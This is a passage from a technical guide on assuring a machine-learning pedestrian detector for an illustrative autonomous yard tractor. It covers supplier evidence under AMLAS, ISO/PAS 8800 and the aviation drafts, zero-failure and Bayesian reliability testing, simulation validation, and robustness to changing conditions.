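Assigning more tractors to each supervisor would make the events less rare, but the supervisor would have less attention for each tractor. An alarm would help only if it came from a sensor that still worked when the camera and the lidar had failed, and the tractor could then use that sensor to brake automatically.

An engineer can rely on a person much more when the machine is already in a safe state and can wait. If the tractor stops for an unidentified object, the supervisor can look at it from another camera, call someone in the yard and take several minutes to decide whether the tractor may continue. But if nearly every stop is for a cardboard box, the supervisor may start to approve restarts out of habit, without looking. The integrator can measure this by occasionally placing a dummy in front of a stopped tractor during ordinary shifts and recording how often the supervisor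 notices it. That rate is the figure to use in the safety calculation.

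## What the supplier must show about data, training and verification

The yard tractor can meet its target only if the detector misses no more than 1 person in 100. The supplier may well have a test report with that figure, but the integrator can't judge the report without knowing which images the supplier trained on, how it chose the final model and who put the test together.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for producing this evidence during development. AMLAS has six stages and 17 activities, and each stage ends with a written argument that links the evidence to a safety claim. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stop changing. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that it has been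 used in healthcare, cars and aerospace. They say they had conventional models in mind rather than generative ones such as large language models.

The table applies the six stages to the illustrative yard tractor.

| Stage | Output | Weak version | What only the integrator can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements that the detector must meet, with its role in the tractor | "Detects people", with no mention of a yard or a tractor | System safety requirements, operating domain, tractor design |
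| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on the model, with reasons for each | An accuracy target copied from an earlier product | Permitted misses per encounter, stopping distance |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets, results of checks on them | A count of images | Images from the yard, frequency of each condition |
| 4. Training | The model, a log of decisions, internal test results | The final score alone | The number of needless stops the operator will tolerate |
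| 5. Verification | Results on data that had no influence on training | A score on frames from the training videos | The conditions to report separately |
| 6. Deployment | The model running in the system, with integration test results | Results from the supplier's own workstation | The tractor, its sensors and access to the yard |

A complete file is large. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians with a neural network and runs in a simulator. AMLAS calls for 34 artefacts, labelled A to HH, which include requirements, datasets, test results and arguments. The safety case was large even though the researchers chose a minimal operating domain, so a supplier who offers ten pages for a busy freight yard has probably left something out. The researchers believe this was the first comprehensive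 use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators. SMIRK is useful as a published example of how to assemble the evidence, but not as a measure of how well detectors perform today.

### Requirements the model can be tested against

AMLAS explicitly assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. If they are wrong, a supplier can complete all six stages properly and still deliver a detector that is unsuitable for the tractor. The integrator has to justify this assumption in the safety case for the whole machine.

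The next step is to turn a requirement on the component into a figure that its developers can measure. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives a full example for the British standards body BSI, using a road sign detector. Hawkins also led the work on AMLAS, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it independently. One requirement is to detect stop signs in 95 percent of the frames where there is one within 80 metres on the planned path. Others limit false detections and require the reported position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

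Hawkins combines these in a single limit, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision is roughly the area under a graph of precision against recall. Hawkins says that developers must justify the chosen limit against the original requirements. This matters because a detector that finds 92 percent of the stop signs within 80 metres and never raises a false alarm scores about 0.92 and passes, although the original requirement was 95 percent. An integrator should ask for the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the position error separately, even if the supplier trains to a combined score.

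Position has a similar trap. Developers usually measure it by comparing the box the detector draws with a box a person has drawn:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

A box that contains the whole person but is 10 percent too wide and 10 percent too tall has an intersection over union (IoU) of 1/(1.1 × 1.1), or 0.83. A box of the right width that cuts off the bottom 17 percent of the person also scores 0.83. If the tractor judges distance by where the feet meet the ground, the second box makes the person seem further away, and the tractor brakes late. AMLAS gives an example requirement that no box may be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the pedestrian. Read literally, this allows both boxes because it sets no lower limit. Borg and colleagues found evaluating object detectors unintuitive enough to recommend internal training for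 the team, and the integrator's reviewers probably need it too.

### Judging the data

The supplier should have three separate datasets: development data to train the model, internal test data to compare candidate models, and verification data to check the chosen model. Hawkins sets requirements for the data's relevance to the place of use, label accuracy, balance between classes, and completeness across conditions. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, taken on German roads, for a vehicle that will drive in Britain. The last column below lists questions an integrator could still ask.

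| Heading | Requirement | What the developers did | Question for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Did it sit at the same height and angle? |
| Relevance | Images show only signs used in the UK | Removed signs not used there | Which British signs never appear in the German images? |
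| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | Trained the labellers and checked random samples | How many boxes did they check, and how many were wrong? |
| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs | Does the vehicle need to tell the merged signs apart? |
| Completeness | Samples of every viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic fog, glare and rain | Does the model do as well in real rain as in synthetic rain? |

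Merging the wildlife signs balances the classes but doesn't meet the requirement as written. It may be safe, since a driver responds to a deer sign and a cattle sign in much the same way. But the supplier should record the merger as a change to the requirement and give the reason. Otherwise the requirements will gradually change to fit whatever data the supplier already has.

Completeness is harder to achieve than the table suggests. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Some combinations can't occur, which lowers the total, but a supplier who claims complete coverage should be able to show which combinations have no images and which have only synthetic ones.

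Borg and colleagues created training data in a simulator and concluded that this particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, the images in which the detector should find nobody. A simulator contains only the objects that someone has modelled, whereas a freight yard contains flapping tarpaulins, overalls on a hook and reflections in wet concrete. A low false alarm rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the detector will rarely cause needless stops in the yard. SMIRK's safety case also covers only a simulated car, so an integrator who reused the detector in a real one would need new evidence.

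### Judging training and verification

Training produces many candidate models. Hawkins selects one that is Pareto optimal, meaning no other candidate has fewer misses without more false alarms. Several candidates usually qualify. Suppose one model for the tractor misses 1.0 percent of people and causes two needless stops a day, while another misses 0.5 percent and causes six. Neither is better on both counts, so the choice depends on how the integrator weighs collisions against needless stops.

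The supplier's developers may already have made this choice without noticing. Borg and colleagues warn that the formula used to rank candidates contains essential trade-offs, and that the whole project team has to agree on them. An integrator should ask for the formula and the results of the best rejected candidates. It should also ask whether training began from an existing model. The developers Hawkins describes started with a network from an autonomous truck to save time and money, and argued that the two vehicles operate in similar enough scenes. The truck's training data then also shaped the new model, so the supplier should include records of that data in the file.

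If a supplier compares hundreds of candidate models on the same internal test images, the best score is partly luck and is likely to overstate the chosen model's performance. This is why AMLAS requires verification data that has had no influence on training, and why Hawkins has people outside the development team create it. If the model fails verification, the developers retrain it and run the same test again. After several rounds, they have in effect tuned the model to that test, so the supplier should say how many times it has used the verification data and when it last replaced the data.

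Hawkins's verification data deliberately includes extra images of extreme conditions and of difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the overall score no longer estimates the error rate in use, so the integrator needs the results for each condition.

Suppose the tractor's detector misses 0.5 percent of people on dry days and 5.5 percent on wet evenings. The overall rate then depends entirely on the mix:

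| Encounters | Share on wet evenings | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's test | 50% | 3.0% |
| The yard over a year | 10% | 1.0% |
| The yard in December | 40% | 2.5% |

The supplier's figure appears to fail the requirement, while the yearly average just meets it. In December the detector misses people two and a half times as often as the design allows, in weather that may also impair the lidar stop. The supplier can measure the miss rate in each of the two conditions, but only the integrator and the operator can find out what share of encounters happens in each. The report should also give the number of encounters behind each rate, because a rate based on a few dozen is weak evidence.

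The last stage is testing the model in the machine. Borg and colleagues cite research showing that many safety violations can't be detected by testing the model alone, and they tested SMIRK up to the point where the simulated car brakes. Test results also depend on the machine's computer. If the tractor's computer processes five frames a second instead of ten, the detector has half as many chances to find the person, and the supplier's results from a faster computer no longer apply.

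### What three regimes ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, is the only one of the three available to suppliers in final form. ISO (2024) published it in December 2024 and now lists it as due for revision. It covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so a tractor that never leaves private ground may be outside its scope. It addresses inadequate outputs, development errors and random hardware faults, and concentrates on machine learning without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks.

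As Hawkins presents it, the specification requires developers to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement and to analyse how gaps in a dataset could cause harm. They must also report any safety requirement that the AI system doesn't fully meet, or meets for only some inputs. If a supplier reports no weaknesses, it probably hasn't looked for them. This report is probably the most valuable document an integrator can ask for, because it shows where the rest of the machine must compensate. In the road-sign example, the integrator might let the vehicle drive only up to a certain level of fog.

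In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. When EASA introduced the idea, it said assurance should shift to the correctness and completeness of the data, and to the learning and its verification (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). EASA wrote that the main difficulty was to guarantee that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on data it had never seen. EASA replaced the V-model with a W-shaped process. Engineers work down from the requirements through data and training, come back up to check the trained model, go down again to implement it on the aircraft's hardware, and come up a second time to check the result. The first check separates errors in training from errors introduced when engineers fit a well-trained model onto a smaller computer.

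None of this is binding yet. EASA described Issue 02 of its Concept Paper (2024) as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, although it may refer to the paper in individual certification projects. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Level 1, where AI assists people, and Level 2, where people and AI work together. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

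EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Level 3, where a human may be absent during operation. If the yard tractor were an aircraft, it would be at Level 3, which NPA 2025-07 doesn't cover.

The third regime is a draft joint standard from SAE International and the European body EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked examples to follow in June 2027.

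The draft covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and leaves out security and human factors. Engineers first assess what would happen if the function failed, and they can't use the standard for anything above development assurance level C, the level for failures classed as "major". If a single miss by a detector could kill someone, the detector would probably be above that limit. SAE International and EUROCAE justify the limit by the novelty of the technology, and so admit that even full compliance would not be enough evidence for the most critical functions.

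An integrator outside aviation can't claim compliance with either aviation document, but can borrow from both. The W-shaped process is a good reason to ask the supplier for two sets of test results, one for the trained model and one for the model as installed. Given the ceiling, it also makes sense to settle how much authority the detector has before asking for evidence about it.

### Whether process evidence proves anything

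A supplier can balance its classes, train its labellers and log every decision, and still deliver a detector that misses people who crouch beside a wheel. Sceptics conclude that records of this work show diligence rather than safety. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports a related criticism of EASA's learning assurance, that engineers can check some of its objectives only by experiment and others not at all. Borg and colleagues cite other researchers who say that nobody knows how to decide when a safety case has covered a given concern well enough.

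The draft aviation standard seems to lean towards results. SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Paterson and colleagues argue that a safety claim differs from a performance claim because it depends on the system, its surroundings and its hazards. These positions are closer than they sound, because in aviation a separate and mature process has already derived the thresholds from the hazards. A component that meets those thresholds has therefore met a safety requirement, whereas meeting a threshold the supplier chose itself shows only performance.

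Process evidence is needed mainly because test results mean little without it. Suppose the supplier tests the detector on 1,000 recorded encounters and it misses 10, a rate of exactly 1 in 100. Suppose also that 900 of the recordings come from videos the supplier used for training, and that the detector missed nobody in those. All ten misses then come from the 100 new recordings, so the detector misses about 1 in 10 people it hasn't seen before. Even if the lidar stop fails independently of the detector, the tractor misses 1 person in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate. Every statement in the test report is true, and the problem is visible only in the record of where the recordings came from.

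Test data can overlap with training data by accident. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if a supplier sets aside a random fifth of the frames for testing, the test set will contain near-copies of training images. The integrator should ask whether the supplier split the data by frame, by recording or by site.

Process evidence determines which test results the integrator may count, but it never makes up for a poor result or an untested condition.

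### How much to ask for

The more that depends on an AI component, the more evidence its supplier should provide. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort should reflect both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI. Under its rule for AI-based tools used by approved organisations, a tool may not need qualification (the formal check that it is fit for the task) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

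The rule applies well to the supplier's own tools. Hawkins's developers used generative AI to add rain and glare to images, and checked only random samples of the output. Because this falls short of full verification, they would need some evidence about the generator itself under EASA's standard. They might not need that evidence if they had checked every image. Similarly, a supplier might not need evidence about software that draws boxes around people if a labeller examines each box before approving it.

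The rule doesn't cover the detector, even though the lidar stop also watches the tractor's path. EASA states the rule for tools, and the lidar stop doesn't fully verify the camera's output. It may itself miss 1 object in 100, and fog can defeat both. AMLAS has a more suitable principle for components: redundancy from parts without machine learning may reduce what the trained component has to achieve, as long as the requirement reflects this. The detector's requirement has already been lowered from 1 miss in 10,000 to 1 in 100 because of the lidar stop. The supplier still has to show in full that the detector meets the lower requirement.

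### When the supplier withholds its data

Suppliers often have reasons to withhold training data, such as trade secrets or the privacy of the people pictured. The integrator should therefore find out exactly what the supplier refuses, because a supplier that won't hand over the images may still allow someone to inspect them. EASA suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment, and an integrator can ask the same. An assessor bound by confidentiality could visit the supplier, check a sample of labels, look for recordings that appear in both training and test data, count the images for each condition, and report the findings without copying any images.

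A written description is the next best thing. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) describes a planned standard for documenting datasets and models, with templates. A template makes gaps visible because the supplier has to fill in each field or leave it blank. But the answers are the supplier's own claims, so the integrator should check the ones that matter.

The integrator should also collect its own test data, even when the supplier is open. It could record staged encounters in the yard, using dummies or staff behind barriers, and never give the recordings to the supplier. This rules out the most serious doubt about the supplier's own test, which is that the detector may have been trained on the test data. However, an integrator that doesn't know what the training data contained has less guidance on what to test. If it knew that the data contained no crouching people, it would test crouching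 people first. Otherwise it has to search more widely, and it may never think of the posture that the detector misses.

The integrator has to compensate for every remaining gap elsewhere in the design. It could limit the tractor to conditions the integrator has tested itself, or lower the tractor's speed. It could also rely less on the camera and more on the lidar stop, provided it has evidence that the two don't fail together. If the supplier refuses inspection, gives no description and won't say which version of the model it is delivering, the integrator can't tie its own tests to the product it will receive. The integrator should then reject the detector, or use it only where its output can't affect safety.

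## How much testing supports a reliability claim

Suppose the yard tractor's supplier has disclosed everything the integrator asked for, and the integrator has tested the detector on encounters the supplier never saw. The detector found the person every time. This result supports a miss probability of 1 in 100 only if the test contained enough encounters and they were similar enough to those that will occur in the yard.

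### The zero-failure calculation

Let p be the probability that the detector misses the person in an encounter. If the encounters are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as real use, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1 person in 100 gets through 100 encounters without a miss 37 percent of the time, so 100 clean encounters are weak evidence. To claim a miss probability of at most p with 95 percent confidence, the integrator needs a test that a detector exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5 percent of the time:

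(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, n is roughly 3/p. The table applies this to the illustrative tractor.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Test needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 100 | 299 encounters |
| The whole tractor misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | 29,956 encounters |
| The tractor has at most one collision per million hours | About 3 million hours |

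The last two rows describe the same test in different units, since the yard produces one encounter per 100 hours.

The 95 percent describes the test, not the probability that the detector is good enough. Good detectors also often fail the test. A detector that misses 1 person in 200, half the permitted rate, passes only 22 percent of the time, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 passes 74 percent of the time. A supplier whose detector only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail.

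If the detector misses one person in the 299 encounters, confidence in the 1 in 100 limit drops from 95 percent to about 80 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the result now supports only a limit of about 1.6 in 100. For a test with k misses, the condition becomes

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, for i from 0 to k

If one miss is allowed, the required number of encounters, n, rises to 473. A supplier's report of 10 misses in 1,000 encounters supports only a claim that the miss rate is at most about 1.7 in 100, even though the observed rate is exactly 1 in 100.

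### Staged encounters

At the yard's natural rate, 299 encounters take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years for one tractor running day and night. The integrator also can't let an unproven tractor drive among people for that long, so it has to stage the encounters with dummies or staff behind barriers. At ten an hour, 299 encounters take about four working days, and the 29,956 needed for the whole tractor take about 3,000 hours.

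But the calculation requires each condition to appear in the test as often as it does in real use, and in a staged test the test plan determines how often each condition appears. Volunteers know that the tractor is coming and tend to walk upright and wear clean jackets, and testers prefer dry weather, so the test may include these conditions more often than real use does.

Suppose 30 of the 299 encounters take place on wet evenings, which matches the yard's yearly share of 10 percent. If there are no misses, the test supports the limit of 1 miss in 100 for the year as a whole. For wet evenings alone, 30 encounters without a miss support a miss rate of at most 9.5 in 100. In December, when 40 percent of encounters happen on wet evenings, the integrator can't rule out an overall miss rate of nearly 4 in 100. Supporting a separate limit of 1 in 100 for wet evenings would take 299 wet-evening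 encounters without a miss.

The integrator can improve the plan by recording how people move around the yard, then staging postures, clothing and light in the proportions it observed. The plan will still omit any posture that occurs only once a year and wasn't recorded.

### Failures too rare to test for

Much safety-critical software has a far stricter reliability target than the tractor. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

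Fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six experimental programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be fixed before the trend reached the reliability target. Their estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They didn't think this would help with real-time systems such as flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. The tractor is easier to test because people rarely enter its path, and staging produces encounters about 1,000 times as fast as they occur in the yard. Its target of 10⁻⁶ per hour also falls in what Butler and Finelli call the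 moderate range, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷, so testing it is expensive but possible.

Testing the camera and the lidar stop about 300 times each and multiplying the results would take less effort than testing the whole tractor, but it is valid only if the two fail independently. To show directly that the lidar stop fails in at most 1 in 100 of the encounters the camera misses, the integrator needs 299 camera misses. At one miss per 100 encounters, that takes 29,900 encounters, almost exactly as many as testing the whole tractor requires. Butler and Finelli show that assuming independence can badly underestimate how often two programs fail together. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts a shared failure once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably not reveal the difference.

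Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its highest integrity level, but also notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

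The best-known figures for cars come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The calculations below assume a test fleet of 100 cars that drive around the clock at 25 mph.

| What the test must show at 95% confidence | Fatalities | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
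| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". Based on the table, testing for a more frequent event may partly solve this problem. Crashes are far easier to count than deaths, and failures to detect a person are easier to count than collisions. The integrator then has to justify the link between the more frequent event and the rarer one. For the tractor, that link is the cautious assumption that it hits every person it fails to detect.

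### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-failure calculation leaves out what engineers knew before testing began, but Bayesian inference can include it. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, though, and if the test contains no failures, the result may depend mostly on the parts they could not justify.

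Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no real system could go. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. When the test has no failures, that prior puts probability θ exactly at ε. It puts the rest just above the claimed limit p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to expose. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is

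c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many fatality-free miles would show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, given some prior confidence that it meets a goal of a hundredth of the human fatality rate. The car needs 69 million miles if that confidence is 90 percent and 476 million if it is 10 percent, compared with RAND's figure of 275 million. The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same probability of failure, that miles are independent, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change.

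For the tractor's detector, suppose the goal is a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and the claim is still 1 in 100:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The arithmetic in the last row is correct, since an assessor who is already 95 percent confident needs no test to reach that level. The row also shows how much the amount of testing needed depends on the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally, on the record of similar systems, and on simulation. Such evidence could justify a high figure for the lidar stop, but it is hard to see what would justify 90 percent for a neural network that nobody can inspect. The integrator also mustn't use the same test results both to set the prior and to update it.

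A single failure greatly increases the testing this method requires. If no detector can have a miss rate below 1 in a million and prior confidence is 90 percent, one miss raises the requirement for the tractor's detector from 83 encounters to about 990, compared with 473 in the classical calculation. Under the least favourable prior, a good detector would now have the minimum miss rate, which makes a miss almost impossible, so a miss is strong evidence that the detector is not good. The result therefore depends on a minimum miss rate that nobody can measure. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect for cars. After one fatality, their method needed 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, while a uniform prior needed 1.15 billion. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test.

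Researchers have since extended the method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) built it into reusable safety arguments and found that strong prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure, which may be more useful to an operator than a limit on the failure rate. For example, if all miss rates seem equally likely beforehand, 299 clean encounters give only about a 50 percent chance that the next 299 will also be clean. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages and uses the safe operation so far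 to justify the next stage. For the tractor, that might mean starting with one machine in a fenced area.

### Weighting failures by the operational profile

A different approach looks inside the overall failure rate. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a paper that Zhao also co-wrote, divide the possible inputs of a classifier into many small cells and calculate

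λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where λ is the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong, Opᵢ is the probability that an input in real use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. They estimate Opᵢ from the density of data collected in operation, and λᵢ by sampling many slightly different inputs in the cell. They then combine the uncertainties of all the estimates to obtain an upper limit on λ.

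The calculation depends on seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct answers are at least a certain distance apart, and the data are good enough to estimate that distance.
- The data represent real use.
- Every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
- The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates for all the cells are independent.
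- For images, where engineers can only sample some of the cells, this sampling causes most of the uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues concede that the second assumption often fails, because developers usually collect training data with similar numbers of each class rather than in the proportions found in real use. The fourth assumption seems more troubling. Most cells contain no data, so nobody knows the correct answer there, and the method treats the model's own most common output as correct. If a detector consistently missed people in such a cell, the method would count its answers as right.

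The first results give some reason for concern. They come from three artificial datasets in which each input is a point in a square:

| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability | Upper limit (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the main example, the upper limit is less than a third of the error rate on the test data. The voting may partly explain this. The published limits also match the paper's formula only if the figures listed as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the first limit should be about 0.88 percent. An integrator should find out why such an estimate differs from a plain test result before preferring it.

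With images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images into a few features, estimate the profile over those features and test a sample of cells. Each cell still covers only small changes to an image, not a change from dry weather to fog. For the tractor, the weighting principle is more useful than the tiny cells. The integrator already distinguishes dry days from wet evenings, so it can weight the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of encounters and carry the uncertainty in both figures into the total. Dong and colleagues also suggest using their estimates as the prior knowledge that conservative Bayesian inference needs, but any error in the estimates would carry over into the prior.

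### Errors that make a test look stronger than it is

Counting frames instead of encounters can easily exaggerate the amount of testing. The detector processes ten frames a second and an encounter lasts two seconds, so 300 frames amount to 15 encounters. Fifteen encounters without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is at most 18 in 100. Encounters can also resemble each other. If ten volunteers each walk out 30 times in the same jacket on the same evening, the 300 encounters may contain little more information than ten.

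*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may not be independent. One counterintuitive finding is that a few failures can allow confidence in a reliability limit to grow towards certainty. A plausible explanation is that a long run of successes may only mean that the tests were all alike, and a few isolated failures show that they weren't.

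An integrator, like a supplier, can tune the system to the test. If the integrator lowers the detection threshold until the detector finds everyone in the recordings, it needs new encounters for the acceptance test.

Retesting until the detector passes is harder to spot, because each test may be sound by itself. A detector with a miss rate just above the 1 in 100 limit has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 299 new encounters. If the team allows ten attempts and reports only the pass, the chance rises to 40 percent. A team that expects to need up to ten attempts could require 99.5 percent confidence in each, which takes 528 encounters per attempt. Extending a test after a miss also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose the team plans 299 encounters but, after one miss, extends the test to 473 and passes the detector if it misses no more. A detector exactly at the limit then has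 a 7.6 percent chance of passing, not 5 percent. The team should fix the number of encounters and the pass rule before testing starts, and report every attempt.

The last common error is to apply an old version's results to a new one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a new version of a car needs when the earlier version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough to support the claim for that version. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs 19 million. If they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the first version did. It needs more because the engineers began with a strong belief that the first version met the engineering goal, but have only a weaker belief that the second is at least as good as the first.

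After 83 clean encounters with the old detector, the same formula gives 24 further encounters for the tractor at 99 percent and 218 at 80 percent. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so 99 percent would be hard to defend. The integrator should usually plan to repeat the acceptance test for each new version and include the cost in the supply contract.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce thousands of encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. It can also vary one condition at a time, such as the angle of the sun. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated miles would far exceed RAND's 275 million if each provided as much evidence as a real one.

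To find out what a simulated encounter is worth, the integrator can recreate real encounters in the simulator and compare the results one by one. Similar overall miss rates aren't enough, because the simulated detector might miss different people. The important cases are those in which the real detector misses someone and the simulated one doesn't:

P(real miss) ≤ P(simulated miss) + P(real miss and simulated detection)

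Suppose the detector misses nobody in a million simulated encounters, which limits the first term on the right to about 3 in a million. The integrator then recreates 299 real encounters in simulation and finds none where the detector misses the person in reality but detects them in simulation. By the zero-failure calculation, this supports a limit of only 1 in 100 on the second term. The limit on the total is therefore still about 1 in 100, hardly better than the 299 real encounters would support alone. To support 1 in 10,000 this way, the integrator would need about 30,000 real encounters for comparison, which would be enough to test the tractor directly.

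The comparison also has to use encounters that were not used to adjust the simulator, and it is valid only for the conditions it covers. Even if a simulator matches reality on dry days, the detector may perform much better in simulated rain than in real rain.

The integrator can avoid part of this problem by simulating only what it understands well. It can feed the controller invented detections and delays instead of images, and check whether the tractor stops in time for every permitted slope and load. Brake tests can validate the simulated physics with far fewer trials than a test of perception would need.

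Simulation is also useful for finding failures, and a simulator needs much less validation for this than for showing that failures are rare. If the simulated detector loses a person who crouches against a low sun, the integrator can stage that encounter in the yard the next clear evening. If the real detector loses the person too, the integrator has found a weakness that a random sample of 299 encounters could easily have missed.

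## Showing that the component holds up when conditions change

A test of 299 encounters without a miss supports a claim about the mix of conditions in that test. Once the yard tractor is in service, the weather changes, fog may become thicker than the operating domain allows, dirt collects on the lens, and someone may try to fool the camera. These need separate tests because the tractor should respond differently to each.

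| What changes | Test | Measure | What a pass shows | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variation inside the operating domain | Stage encounters in each listed condition | Miss rate per encounter, by condition | The detector meets its limit in those conditions | Its performance in combinations nobody tested |
| Conditions outside the domain | Move from permitted to forbidden conditions, gradually and suddenly | Share of trials in which the tractor stops in time | The tractor recognises those exits from its domain | That it recognises exits nobody listed |
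| Degraded sensors or hardware | Introduce faults in increasing steps | Fault size at which the detector fails, and at which the alarm sounds | The alarm comes before the failure, for those faults | The effect of other faults, or of several together |
| Deliberate attack | Let an independent team try to cause misses, with stated knowledge and access | Share of attempts that succeed, and the effort they take | The detector resisted those attacks | Its resistance to a different or better-informed attacker |

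### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose the integrator is considering another detector for the tractor, which misses 10 percent of people in night rain and 0.1 percent in all other conditions. If q is the share of encounters that take place in night rain, the overall miss rate is

m = 0.10 · q + 0.001 · (1 − q)

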